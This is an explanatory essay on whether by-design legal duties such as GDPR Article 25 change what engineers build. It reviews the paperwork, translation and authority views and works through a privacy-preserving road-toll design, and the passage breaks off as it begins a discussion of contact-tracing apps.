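# Do by-design value mandates change what engineers build? The privacy record and its lessons for human oversight of AI agents

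## What a by-design mandate is, and how privacy by design became law

A by-design mandate is a legal rule that requires organisations to build a value, such as privacy, into a system from the design stage, but doesn't tell them which technique to use. The best-known example is Article 25, "Data protection by design and by default", of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 14 of the EU's later AI Act is a similar rule, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. People disagree about whether such rules change what engineers build, and privacy offers the longest record to judge by.

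The alternative is a rule that names the technique, such as a law requiring every website to encrypt its traffic or every phone to ask before sharing its location. An inspector can check compliance with such a rule quickly. But engineers may find better methods long before the legislature updates it, and a rule written for websites may make no sense for hospital records. A by-design mandate sets the aim and lets the people who know the system choose the means. The organisation must then work out what the aim requires, and scholars disagree about whether Article 25 is precise enough to make that possible.

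### From an engineering idea to a legal duty

Engineers had the idea of privacy by design before lawmakers did. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum published designs for anonymous messages and untraceable payments. Researchers later called such methods privacy-enhancing technologies, meaning techniques that reduce what a system reveals about people. *A Brief History of Data Protection by Design* (Dewitte, 2023) traces the first legal use of the word "design" to a 1997 German law on online services. The law required anyone "designing and selecting technical equipment" for those services to aim to use as little personal data as possible, or none. In 2001 Germany extended the duty to all systems that process personal data.

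The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor, already referred to measures taken at the time of design, but for a narrower purpose. Lee Bygrave, in *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), found no exact equivalent of the GDPR's Article 25 in the directive, only provisions with "a pronounced security focus".

A Finnish hospital worker was being treated for HIV at the hospital that employed her, and she believed that colleagues had looked at her file. She could not prove it because the patient register was designed to log only the five most recent consultations, and the Finnish courts dismissed her claim. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Finland had failed to protect her against unauthorised access. The judges did not mention privacy by design, but Dewitte reads the ruling as an early hint of it.

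Accounts differ on who invented the phrase. *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (Michelakaki and Barros Vale, 2023) credits the concept to Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of Ontario, Canada, and dates it to the 1990s. Dewitte attributes the term to Peter-Hope Tindall, whose company later claimed in a trademark application to have used it since December 1998. According to Dewitte, Cavoukian popularised the idea in 2009, when she set out seven "foundational principles". The principles, none of which specifies a technique, are to prevent privacy harms instead of repairing them, make privacy the default setting, embed it in the design, keep the system's full functionality, secure data over its whole life, be open to inspection and respect users.

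Regulators took up Cavoukian's version quickly. In 2010 the world's data protection and privacy commissioners, at their annual assembly, acknowledged privacy by design as a component of fundamental privacy protection. Two years later the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, recognised it as a practice for protecting privacy online. Neither step put a general legal duty on companies, but the GDPR later did, although the EU's own privacy regulators had wanted the law to go further. Dewitte notes that their early conception of the principle covered "hardware and software engineers", and that lawmakers did not keep all of it.

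### What Article 25 requires

Under the GDPR, personal data are any information about an identifiable person, and processing covers nearly anything an organisation does with them, from collection to deletion. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll bureau does. Controllers must follow a set of principles. Data minimisation allows them to process only the personal data necessary for their purpose, and purpose limitation bars them from using data for purposes incompatible with those stated at collection. National regulators, called data protection authorities, enforce these rules, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they sit together, issues common guidelines.

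Paragraph 1 of Article 25 begins by listing what the controller must take into account. The first item is "the state of the art", meaning the methods available at the time. This standard changes as methods do, so a controller that chose a sound anonymisation method in 2018 may have to replace it once researchers have broken it. The second is "the cost of implementation". Controllers may weigh the cost of a measure against the protection it provides, but the article gives no figure or ratio for doing so. The third is the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, so a hospital's records may call for different measures than a bakery's mailing list. The last is the risk to the "rights and freedoms" of the people concerned, which can be grave even when a leak costs the company nothing.

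Having weighed these, the controller must implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures". Paragraph 1 names only one measure, pseudonymisation (replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately), and gives it as an example. Michelakaki and Barros Vale quote the EDPB's view that privacy-enhancing technologies "in themselves do not necessarily cover the obligations of Article 25". Staff training and access rules count as organisational measures. This matters to anyone looking for effects in software, because a company can respond to Article 25, in part legitimately, without changing any code.

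The measures must put the data protection principles into practice "in an effective manner", so a deletion tool that nobody runs would fall short. The measures must also be in place both when the controller determines the means of processing, which is roughly the design stage, and during the processing itself. The first requirement makes this a rule about design. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found some regulators willing to establish a breach before any processing had taken place, while others were reluctant to act that early.

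Paragraph 2 contains a separate duty on defaults. If the user changes nothing, the system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. That limit covers how much data the controller collects, how far it processes them, how long it stores them and who can access them. Data must not become accessible to "an indefinite number" of people without the individual's intervention, so a social network that makes every new profile public by default would struggle to comply. Paragraph 2 still requires "appropriate" measures, but it does not repeat paragraph 1's list of cost, risk and state of the art. Compliance is also easier to check from outside, because anyone can install an app and look at its settings.

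Paragraph 3 lets controllers use an approved certification as partial evidence that they comply. Standards bodies have tried to supply the detail that the law omits. In 2023, for instance, the International Organization for Standardization adopted a privacy-by-design standard for consumer products. The standard has 30 requirements, but meeting them does not amount to complying with the GDPR.

### Whom it binds

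Article 25 applies to controllers. A firm that writes and sells software but doesn't process anyone's data itself has no duty under it, even if thousands of controllers use its product. Dewitte calls the premise that controllers always design their own systems "inherently-flawed" and points out that the old German rules did not depend on it.

The GDPR itself offers these other firms only encouragement. Under Recital 78, part of the non-binding preamble, producers "should be encouraged to take into account the right to data protection" (quoted in the EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default*). Any firmer pressure has to come from customers, because controllers must answer for their systems and so have reason to demand suitable products from suppliers. Michelakaki and Barros Vale add two qualifications. A company that acts as a processor once its product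 is in use may have been a controller while developing it, for example because it handled personal data at that stage. Authorities have also begun to examine how controllers supervise their processors, and one treated a failure to audit a processor as a breach of Article 25.

The wording of Article 25 has not changed since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, but an amendment is under discussion. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, covers changes on breach notification, pseudonymisation and AI training but does not mention Article 25. The article came up later, in talks among national governments in the Council. In June 2026 the Council presidency circulated a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that listed the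 "inclusion of processors under the scope of Article 25" among the compromise measures. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks with the Parliament could begin only once the Parliament had its own position. *Digitaler Omnibus*, published by the German news site netzpolitik.org in mid-November, still described the GDPR changes as planned. If the June proposal becomes law, the duty will extend to processors such as cloud hosts and payroll bureaus, but not to software makers that process no data.

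### From legal text to running system

Article 25 has to pass through several steps before it becomes working software, and the duty can get lost at any of them. Take a parcel company whose app records where its couriers go. The legal text limits the company to necessary data, kept for a necessary period. The legal department turns this into a policy of keeping location data only as long as the company needs it. A product manager has to turn the policy into a testable requirement, such as deleting each route 30 days after delivery. The requirement becomes a task that competes with others for an engineer's time. An engineer then writes the code, perhaps a job that runs every night. Finally, the job has to work in the live system and also delete the routes from backups and other copies, such as one the analytics team made.

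A company can have an admirable policy without turning it into a requirement for its engineers, and it can have correct code that someone has switched off. Evidence that one step was completed is therefore only weak evidence that the next one was.

The chain often runs through several companies as well. For *Privacy in ERP Systems*, Pang, Labunets and Gadyatskaya (2026) interviewed nine consultants and managers and seven developers at a consultancy in the Netherlands. The consultancy worked with enterprise resource planning systems, the large packages that businesses use for payroll, purchasing and accounts. A vendor such as Microsoft or SAP writes the package, the consultancy adapts and configures it, and the customer decides which employees may see which records. Some of the managers assumed the product was already compliant because the vendor supplied privacy certificates with it. One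 consultant considered the customer responsible for what went into the system. But customers did not always act as if they were in charge of data protection. One developer regularly asked for test files and got real wage data. The customer would normally be the controller of its employees' records, and so the party that Article 25 binds, but it had written none of the software.

### When a mandate has made a difference

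A mandate has shaped a technical decision if the decision would have been different without it. This is separate from whether the system is lawful. A company that deletes old records to save on storage may comply with the GDPR even though the GDPR did not influence its decision. A new privacy policy or job title does not meet the test unless it changed the system. A developer who has never heard of Article 25 may still build something different because of it, if a supplier changed a default setting to satisfy worried customers. A decision can also pass the test without protecting anyone, as when engineers add a consent screen that users click away.

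The test is hard to apply to Article 25 for two reasons. The GDPR began to apply across the EU on a single day, so no group of European companies remained under the old rules for comparison. Article 25 also took effect with the rest of the regulation, including its fines and its separate rules on security and storage. When a company builds a deletion routine, it may be impossible to tell which article prompted it.

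Each kind of evidence covers part of the question. Interviews can reveal people's reasons. One developer interviewed by Pang and colleagues attributed the work of limiting what each role can see to the GDPR, and said that otherwise "nobody would have been bothered about that". This bears directly on the question, but it is a self-report from a volunteer at a single firm, and the researchers warn that interviewees may have inflated the importance of privacy in their jobs. An experiment can isolate a cause by giving some programmers a privacy instruction and others none, but the task is small and involves no manager, deadline or regulator. Audits of shipped software show what it does but not why. Enforcement files can document a design in detail, sometimes along with the change that a regulator ordered, but they over-represent failures that somebody noticed. Collections of these files are also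 selective. Michelakaki and Barros Vale discuss the 92 cases they judged most important, from a larger pool in which more than 150 regulators' decisions mentioned Article 25.

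## Three views of whether the mandate changes what engineers build

Researchers hold three broad views on whether privacy mandates change technical decisions. On the paperwork view, companies respond with symbolic compliance, meaning policies, forms and job titles that signal obedience while the system stays the same. On the translation view, the mandate fails until someone turns the value into engineering requirements. On the authority view, the mandate works where regulators enforce it and people inside the company have the power to act on it. The views overlap, and Ari Waldman, an American law professor and a leading proponent of the paperwork view, also collected useful evidence for the other two.

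### The paperwork view

The theory behind this view comes from employment law. Lauren Edelman studied why American workplaces were still so unequal fifty years after the Civil Rights Act banned discrimination at work. She found that courts and the federal equal-employment agency had come to judge employers by their anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and diversity officers, even when the employers still failed to hire or promote minorities. She called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates end up shaping what it means. *Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) summarises her findings and applies them to privacy.

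Edelman's account begins with a vague statute, the Civil Rights Act, which did not define discrimination or tell courts how to recognise it. Personnel managers and company lawyers therefore had to explain to employers what the law required, and they presented it as a matter of avoiding lawsuits. To avoid them, they wrote policies, set up grievance procedures and created new posts, which spread from firm to firm as professionals exchanged ideas. An employee with a complaint now took it first to a company officer, who applied the company's rules. Company staff came to decide what the law meant in everyday practice, and management lawyers could point to the internal procedure when an employee tried to go to court.

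Judges completed the sequence in stages. At first they only mentioned a company's procedures in their rulings. Later they treated the procedures as relevant evidence, and some eventually accepted their mere existence as enough to prove that the employer had not discriminated. The Supreme Court encouraged this in 1986, when it suggested that a well-designed grievance procedure could help protect an employer from liability for sexual harassment, and in 1998, when it turned that suggestion into a formal defence.

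Waldman accepts that such structures can do good, since a fair grievance procedure gives victims a hearing. They become a problem when a company gives its diversity officer no power and a court still counts her appointment in the company's favour.

#### From a vague duty to a completed form

Waldman sees the same sequence under way in privacy law, and he gives Article 25 as an example of the vagueness that starts it. In a separate article, which Dewitte quotes, he called Article 25 a "catch-all provision that has no identity of its own".

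Suppose the parcel company that tracks its couriers asks its privacy lawyer what Article 25 requires. The article covers risks to the couriers, but the lawyer works for the company and also worries about fines, lawsuits and bad press. Because the company may one day have to convince a regulator that it took care, she introduces an impact assessment form, a training video and a sign-off before each release. A product manager fills in the form and writes that the location data are necessary for deliveries. The engineers watch the video. A reviewer sees that the form is complete and approves the release. They have all done what the company asked without changing the database, which still holds every route the couriers have taken.

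Waldman's interviews support parts of this account. The privacy professionals and lawyers he asked knew that "risk" in the GDPR means risk to individuals, but a deputy general counsel said that many of the programmes he had seen were "more based on organizational risks". Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with an executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". Software vendors respond to this concern by marketing compliance tools as a way to prepare for audits.

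The GDPR requires companies to keep records, and a regulator could hardly check a large company without them, so a paper trail is not in itself a sign of bad faith. Because a company can fill in the same form after a real redesign or instead of one, counting forms cannot settle whether the paperwork view is right.

#### How regulators come to accept the paperwork

Waldman's main evidence for this last stage comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which settles most of its privacy cases through consent decrees, in which a company accepts conditions without a trial. Some decrees require an independent assessor to report on the company's privacy programme about every two years. Waldman distinguishes these assessments from audits because an assessor may rely on what management asserts, whereas an auditor examines evidence and reaches her own conclusions.

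The first assessment of Google under its 2011 decree found, in wording close to that of the FTC's order, that the company had a process for identifying privacy risks. As evidence, the assessor cited Google's own answers to the assessor's questions. Waldman had only a redacted version, so the full report may have contained more evidence, but this is a good example of a company supplying the evidence a regulator uses to judge it.

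Some of Waldman's other examples are weaker. He notes that the FTC's 2000 complaint against the online shop Toysmart mentioned the shop's privacy seal from the certifier TRUSTe. But the FTC was suing Toysmart, and in 2014 it also brought a case against TRUSTe for failing to recheck the sites it had certified. Waldman also objects that the FTC measures a company's encryption against industry standards, which lets the industry set its own baseline. But a regulator has to compare encryption with something, and Article 25 also refers to the state of the art.

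In 2020, Waldman considered the process incomplete and thought it too early to say how far it had gone. *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*, his 2022 follow-up, describes American lawmakers settling on one model for new privacy laws despite the country's polarisation. The model combines individual rights with internal compliance duties, so these laws would make the compliance structures a legal requirement.

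#### What engineers told Waldman

For his earlier study, *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed nearly 80 engineers, programmers and web designers over 16 months in 2016 and 2017. He reported on those who worked or had worked for high-tech companies, from start-ups to Google and Facebook, and on 14 lawyers at private firms.

Many of the engineers had a narrow idea of privacy. Some thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data. Nine explicitly associated it with encryption, and one said many of his colleagues believed that "if I encrypt the data, it's private". Eleven remembered privacy coming up only when they joined the company, in one case during a five-minute talk. Many did not know of any privacy checklist or assessment tool. Several had never met a privacy specialist at work, so they made privacy decisions themselves as questions arose.

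Google set up a privacy team in 2010 after several failures. Former employees told Waldman that the team reviewed products at the end of the design process and mainly asked whether anyone could hack them. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". The lawyers had even less contact with the design work, and most relied on a client's in-house counsel or chief technology officer to tell them what the engineers were doing. One partner said she wrote privacy policies for the FTC because nobody else read them.

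Waldman recruited about a third of his interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, and he does not claim that they represent the industry. The larger limitation for Article 25 is that he interviewed only people in the United States, which had no such law, and finished before the GDPR began to apply. The study shows that a company can have a privacy office without its engineers noticing, but it cannot show how engineers respond to a binding duty to design for privacy.

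Waldman (2021) went beyond interviews in *Industry Unbound*. According to ZDNET, he embedded himself in three unnamed companies and sat in on meetings. He also drew on internal documents and interviews with scores of technology workers. *Plus ça change*, Cofone and Lalande's review of the book, highlights his phrase for what he saw, "the performance of privacy". Waldman describes firms spending millions of dollars and hiring thousands of privacy staff, some of whom translate legal requirements into technical specifications. But he argues that companies organise this work in ways that push privacy to the margins of design. He adds that some companies use many of these tactics, some use a few and "some use none". The paperwork view is therefore best read as describing a common tendency, which leaves open why some companies differ.

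### The translation view

Engineers work from requirements that they can test. If an app must reject passwords shorter than twelve characters, a tester can enter one with eleven and check that the app rejects it. A requirement to "respect privacy" doesn't specify what to test or what result counts as passing. Two competent testers could disagree about whether the same app meets it, and neither could prove the other wrong.

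Part of the difficulty is that "privacy" doesn't specify whose information needs protecting, or from whom. Suppose an app stores taxi journeys. Encrypting the database protects passengers from a thief who copies it. But it doesn't stop an employee with a valid login from looking up a former partner's trips, a risk that calls for access limits and logs. Encryption also doesn't stop the company from selling the journeys to advertisers. Storing no journeys would prevent all three, but then passengers could not dispute a fare. An engineer who is told only to protect "privacy" has to choose among these designs without knowing which one the law requires, or which one the company or the passengers want.

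Privacy can also fail when every component works. If one team publishes anonymous journey times and another publishes a list of pick-up points, someone who combines the two may be able to identify a passenger. Testing either component alone would not reveal the problem.

On this view, the engineers in Waldman's study behaved much as expected. One asked, "What does the word 'privacy' mean? I don't know." Waldman concluded that many of them found privacy too complex to build into a product and fell back on the simpler concepts of notice and security. An engineer can finish an encryption task and show that it works. A company that wanted more from its engineers would have had to tell them what else to build.

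In *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011), published before the GDPR existed, the computer scientists Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz argued that the published principles of privacy by design were too vague to tell engineers how to apply them. They proposed starting from data minimisation, because it makes engineers ask which data each function of a particular system needs. They used two cases, electronic petitions and road tolls, to show that a system can need far less data than a conventional design would collect. Working out which data is needed takes someone who knows both the purpose of the system and the available techniques.

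Official advice of the time illustrates their complaint. As Waldman notes, Europe's data protection authorities told companies in 2014 that putting privacy at the forefront of product development would help them to respect the principles of privacy by design. They recommended that makers of connected devices "apply the principles of Privacy by Design and Privacy by Default". In neither case did they explain what an engineer should do to follow those principles.

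In *Privacy Regulation Cannot Be Hardcoded* (2014), the Dutch law and technology scholars Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes considered an extreme reading of the draft GDPR, under which developers would have to embed data protection rules in the software itself, and rejected it as unworkable. Purpose limitation, for example, is hard to encode. A program can block every use of hospital records that isn't on a list, but someone has to write the list and decide whether a new research project is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital collected the records. That decision requires weighing the circumstances, as a lawyer would, and the program can only enforce it after someone has made it.

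Koops and Leenes concluded that the duty would do more good by fostering the right mindset among the people who develop and run systems. Gürses and her colleagues wanted a more technical approach, but the two positions are compatible because an engineer can build a system that collects less data without reducing all of data protection law to code. Both papers imply that no one can translate the law into a single design for all systems, because what is necessary depends on each system's purpose.

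Since then, regulators and standards bodies have done some of the translating. *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* (Dewitte, 2024) lists a French catalogue of controls, a Spanish guide to design strategies and privacy-enhancing technologies, and Norwegian guidance for each stage of software development. The European Commission asked for a standard on privacy by design in January 2015. According to Dewitte, the resulting standard, which sets out requirements for manufacturers and service providers, appeared in 2022, a long delay for software. Still, these documents weaken any claim that the value is impossible to specify, though it remains unclear whether engineers use them.

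Someone who holds the paperwork view would doubt that better specifications are enough. A company that profits from location data has little reason to ask its engineers for a design that collects less, however clear the specifications are. And staff can treat a detailed list of measures as one more form to fill in. The translation view explains why willing engineers fail, but it is less useful for explaining companies that prefer not to know what the mandate requires.

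### The authority view

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, the law and information scholars whose work prompted Waldman's, reached a more hopeful conclusion. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed chief privacy officers, the executives in charge of a company's privacy policy, in the United States and several European countries. According to Waldman's account of their findings, many of the American officers did more than their country's patchy privacy law required. They treated legal rules as a minimum, called themselves stewards of customers' data and asked what customers would expect. German officers described a similar approach, while officers in the other countries had less room to innovate.

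The American privacy officers paid close attention to the FTC, which enforced a broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices and kept extending it to new kinds of conduct. Following the statutes was therefore not enough, and a company also needed someone who could read the FTC's cases, guess which practices it would target next and warn the engineers in time. News coverage of data breaches added to the pressure, and the growing profession shared what worked.

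An open-ended rule can therefore be stronger than a specific one. When a rule requires whatever is appropriate, and a regulator may later disagree with the company's answer, executives have a reason to listen to an expert before launch, and the expert can ask for more than the text spells out. If the rule instead requires one particular setting, a junior employee can check it and the discussion ends. The advantage of an open-ended rule depends on the regulator, because when nobody is likely to challenge the company's answer, "appropriate" can mean whatever is cheapest. A former general counsel told Waldman that executives and lawyers declined to push for design changes because of "the fairly low risk of an enforcement action from the FTC".

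The officers described two conditions for getting privacy into products. The privacy chief needed access to top executives and the board. Responsibility for privacy also had to spread through the business, with senior managers answerable for it in their own units and trained staff working near the product teams. One aim, in words Waldman quotes from the book, was "positioning privacy as a design requirement rather than a legal matter".

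Some of these companies used checkpoints and impact assessments during design, which the paperwork view treats as symbols. The two views disagree more about who controls these tools than about the tools themselves. An assessment can change a product if its author can delay the launch, but will probably be filed and ignored if she cannot. The GDPR gives people in this role some legal backing by requiring companies with a data protection officer to involve that officer in all data protection matters. But Waldman warns that the officer can also become a symbol if the company keeps her away from design.

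Bamberger and Mulligan chose to interview privacy officers known as leaders in their field, who were describing the success of their own departments. They did not interview engineers. Waldman did, and he found little trace of the officers' ideas, although his interviewees did not necessarily work at the same companies. Both accounts could be accurate, since an officer's policy may never reach the people who write the code.

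Waldman's own interviews contain an exception that supports the authority view. Many of the designers who took privacy seriously worked at companies that had been through a strong regulatory intervention. One, whose employer had been under a consent decree, said, "We just don't want to mess this up." According to Waldman, employees of such companies were much better at describing specific ways they built privacy into products than employees of companies that had only paid a fine or hired one or two people. But an order alone did not ensure this. Google and Facebook had both signed decrees, and Waldman judged Google's privacy structures weak. He thought the outcome depended on how demanding the order was and whether managers were committed to it. To protect his sources, he did not identify the decree the designer meant, so readers cannot compare the order with the product.

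#### Article 25 as an enforceable duty

The American evidence predates the GDPR, but Dewitte makes the corresponding case for Article 25, using 177 decisions by regulators and courts, from 26 authorities in 24 countries, up to the end of 2023. He concedes that the text specifies little about which measures a controller must take, but considers that flexibility essential to fitting measures to risks. Guidance and decisions then fill in the detail. Authorities have required changes ranging from small adjustments to a complete overhaul of the processing.

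Dewitte also writes that having a process matters more than its exact steps, provided it serves a well-defined purpose. Waldman could take the first half of that sentence as an invitation to symbolic compliance. The regulators' decisions can be read either way. The largest group of decisions faulted controllers for missing or inadequate risk assessments, and many others faulted them for poor documentation, so regulators often asked for the kind of paperwork that Waldman distrusts. But they did not always accept it. Ireland's authority, for example, told Meta that internal wiki pages giving only a high-level overview of its measures did not prove compliance.

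Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar based in Norway who traced the roots of Article 25 in earlier EU law, takes a position between this view and the translation view. He treats the article as a binding duty, but Dewitte quotes his warning that its vague and complex wording "impedes the 'regulatory conversation'" with the people who develop information systems. If Bygrave is right, regulators can punish a bad design, but the next team of engineers still won't know what to do differently. Enforcement would then change designs only where someone explains the regulators' decisions in technical terms.

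### Where the views part

The three views imply different answers to five questions that researchers can investigate. None of the scholars set out these predictions in this form, but the predictions follow from their arguments.

| Question | Paperwork view | Translation view | Authority view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone specify the value? | Often yes, but companies choose the reading that disturbs the business least. | Yes in part, through expert work on each system. | Yes, well enough, as officers and regulators settle one case after another. |
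| Does it reach developers? | It arrives as training, checklists and a final sign-off. | The word arrives, and developers take it to mean encryption or notice. | It arrives as a design requirement where privacy officers have standing, and hardly at all elsewhere. |
| Does instruction help? | Little, once deadlines and revenue pull the other way. | A general reminder helps little; concrete requirements or expert help should do much more. | It helps when someone with power over the release stands behind it. |
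| Does shipped software change? | Notices and consent screens change while the flow of data stays much the same. | Features with a clear test improve, and the rest varies with each team's skill. | Change follows regulatory action and is greatest where regulators are active. |
| Does enforcement reach design? | Regulators ask for documents and tend to accept them. | Regulators concentrate on faults that they can state in technical terms. | Regulators order changes to the system, and companies make them. |

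Some findings would fit more than one of the three views. If programmers in an experiment ignore a general reminder about privacy, they may not know what to do, or they may have no reason to care. Giving a second group concrete requirements would help separate these explanations. Similarly, a new consent screen may be merely symbolic, or it may be the one part of the law that someone managed to turn into a specification.

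Orders against individual companies test the three views better, because both the regulator's demands and the company's response leave records. If a company rewrites its software after an order, that is an exception to the paperwork view. How much of the change to credit to authority depends on the order's wording. If the order specifies the technical change, the regulator has already translated the aim into a technical requirement, so the order's success would support both of the other views. An order that states only an aim is closer to a by-design mandate, and a real change in the code would then be stronger evidence that an open duty can work when someone enforces it.

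## Turning data minimisation into a system design

Road tolls are a good test of whether engineers can turn data minimisation into a requirement, because the obvious design collects a lot of personal data and researchers have built one that collects very little. In 2009 the European Commission defined a Europe-wide electronic toll service, in which a unit in the car could record its position by satellite so that drivers paid for the roads they used. A Dutch plan to charge by the kilometre lost its parliamentary majority the same year. Van Haaften says this was partly because the opposition suggested that the authorities could use the unit to follow cars everywhere (*Wouter Van Haaften explores the thorny issue of GNSS based pricing*).

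### Two ways to charge for a road

In the simpler design, the car sends the toll operator its position every second. A car that covers 1,500 kilometres in a month at 80 kilometres an hour sends about 67,500 positions. The operator matches them to roads, adds up the prices and sends a bill. It can easily check the bill, but it can also see where the driver sleeps, works and goes to the doctor. Deleting the names wouldn't help much. Troncoso (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, cites a study of 1.5 million people in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them.

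Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz used the toll case in 2011 to show how an engineer could find a better design. In Troncoso's later version, the engineer first separates the components that the driver controls from those that the operator controls, then lists the data that each task requires. Computing the bill requires locations, charging the driver requires an amount, sending the bill requires an address, and collecting the money requires payment details. The car already has the locations, so if it computes the amount, the operator does not need them.

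But an operator that receives only a total has to trust the driver, who has a reason to tamper with the unit. Balasch, Rial, Troncoso and colleagues solved this problem with cryptography in *PrETP* and built a working prototype.

The design's main tool is a commitment, which hides a number like a sealed envelope and prevents the sender from changing it later. For each kilometre, the car makes a sealed record of the place and time, a commitment to the price, and a proof that the price comes from the operator's tariff. The proof doesn't reveal which price it is. At the end of the month, the car sends all of these to the operator, along with the total fee.

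To commit to a price p, the car picks a random number r and computes

c = g^p · h^r (mod n)

where g, h and n are public numbers. The random r prevents the operator from finding p by trying every price in the tariff. Multiplying the commitments for two kilometres gives

c₁ · c₂ = g^(p₁ + p₂) · h^(r₁ + r₂) (mod n)

which is a commitment to the sum of the two prices. The operator can therefore multiply a whole month's commitments and check the result against the total fee and the sum of the random numbers, both of which the car sends. If one kilometre cost 10 cents and the next cost 30, the operator can confirm that the two cost 40 cents together without learning either price. The tariff proof stops a driver from hiding one kilometre priced at minus 50 euros among a thousand honest ones.

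This arithmetic cannot show that the car reported its real route, so the system also needs spot checks. A roadside camera photographs a number plate, and the toll authority passes the time and place to the operator. The operator asks the car to open its record for that kilometre. A driver who switched off the unit or faked its position will have no matching record. An honest driver reveals only that kilometre, where the camera had already photographed the car.

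| Party | If the car sends every location | If the car computes the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Its positions until it sends them | All its positions, in encrypted form, and the price of each kilometre |
| Toll operator | The driver's identity, every position and the fee | The driver's identity, the total fee, the number of kilometres, the sealed records and any kilometre opened in a spot check |
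| Toll authority | Camera records, if it looks for cars with the unit switched off | Camera records from the spot checks |

Drivers no longer have to trust the operator with their movements, but they must trust the unit, which the operator supplies. A dishonest unit could hide positions in its encrypted messages. Balasch and colleagues also assume that the authority never uses a faked photograph to ask about a place. The operator relies on drivers not knowing where the cameras are, but each spot check reveals to the car where a camera was, so drivers could pool this information and avoid the cameras. In *The Phantom Tollbooth*, Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues studied toll systems in which drivers collude this way.

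The operator still knows how many kilometres the car drove and the total price, and it might work out likely routes from the combinations of prices that fit both figures. Balasch and colleagues suggest adding fake kilometres with a price of zero, which would take more computing and more data.

The prototype unit cost $500, though mass production would make it much cheaper. With the longest encryption keys, it could keep up with a car only at speeds up to 57 kilometres an hour, so a commercial unit would need shorter keys or an extra chip. It sent roughly as much data each month as it would have by sending every position. At the highest security level, the operator would need 36 servers to check the bills of a million cars. The design also made the tariff rigid, because the operator had to sign every possible price in advance. The prototype had nine prices, for three types of road at three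 times of day, and each applied to a whole kilometre. If a driver left the motorway halfway through a kilometre, no signed price covered that mix of roads, so the contract would have to specify which price to charge.

Troncoso came to think that "data minimization" was a bad metaphor for this kind of work. The car still records every position, so the system as a whole may hold as much data as before. The engineers have instead minimised the trust that drivers must place in others. That aim becomes a testable requirement that the operator must not be able to learn a car's position except in a spot check.

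The design also affects the legal argument. An operator could once claim that data on every location were necessary to verify the bill. That claim is much harder to make after someone has built a system that verifies the bill without those data.

All of this depends on defining privacy as protection from surveillance by the operator. Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, objects that people who talk about building in privacy often don't define the term, and compares this to promising "democracy by design" without choosing between direct and representative democracy.

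A workable design did not change the toll industry. A decade later, *P4TC* (Fetzer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) reported that existing toll systems still identified users and could be used to trace their movements.

### Strategies between the law and the technique

Few engineers would get from the rule "collect only necessary data" to the technique of multiplying cryptographic commitments without help. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a Dutch computer scientist, proposed eight privacy design strategies as an intermediate step. They are more concrete than a legal principle but don't specify a technique. Radboud University's *Privacy design strategies* presents them as a way to treat privacy like any other requirement, from the first concept to the finished system.

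Four of the strategies concern the data, and the toll system uses all of them. It minimises data by having the car send a fee instead of a route. It separates the processing by having each car work out its own bill, so no central database of journeys exists. It abstracts the data, or reduces the detail, by reporting a monthly total, and it hides data with commitments and encrypted storage.

The other four concern how the organisation behaves: inform people, give them control, enforce a privacy policy and demonstrate compliance with it. A toll operator that stored every position could do all four by telling drivers about the database, letting them download their journeys, adopting a policy and keeping records showing that staff followed it. *The trouble with Article 25 and how to fix it* traces this split to the GDPR. Some of the regulation's principles uphold people's rights against a controller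 that has their data, while data minimisation is meant to keep the controller from getting the data at all. A company that can choose will often find the first kind cheaper.

Engineers who choose to hide the prices still need to know that a suitable commitment scheme exists. Troncoso describes cryptographic solutions as well established but expensive, and says they require expertise.

The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on Article 25 help with the early steps by listing "key elements" for each GDPR principle. For data minimisation, these include avoiding personal data where possible, using aggregated data and making no more copies than necessary. A toll operator that worked through the list would at least have to ask why it wanted the locations. But Dewitte points out that the elements are neither exhaustive nor binding, and the guidelines don't settle whether an operator must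 pay for the cryptographic design when its competitors use the simple one.

ISO 31700, the 2023 standard for consumer products, is mostly about organising the work. A company has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, design and test privacy controls, and plan for breaches and for the end of the product's life. It does not prescribe a design method or a technology, so in principle either of the two opposite toll designs could meet it.

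An earlier international standard on privacy engineering, ISO/IEC TR 27550, has a related gap. *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso, 2020) found that the standard treated "policy and consent noncompliance" as a threat to address. A cryptographer would worry about what the operator could learn, but an engineer who starts from the standard's list of threats has little reason to look for a technique that keeps information from the operator.

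### Contact tracing in 2020

Privacy did determine the architecture of one widely used system. In March 2020, health officials could not keep up with phoning everyone who had met a person with COVID-19, so researchers proposed that phones warn people instead. In the main proposals, phones broadcast short-lived random codes over Bluetooth and recorded the codes of phones nearby.

In a centralised design, a server creates the codes and records whose they are. When a user tests positive, her phone uploads the codes it has received, and the server identifies whom to warn. Whoever controls the server can learn who met whom and for how long, including contacts who never test positive. Singapore pioneered this design and later gave its police access to the data.

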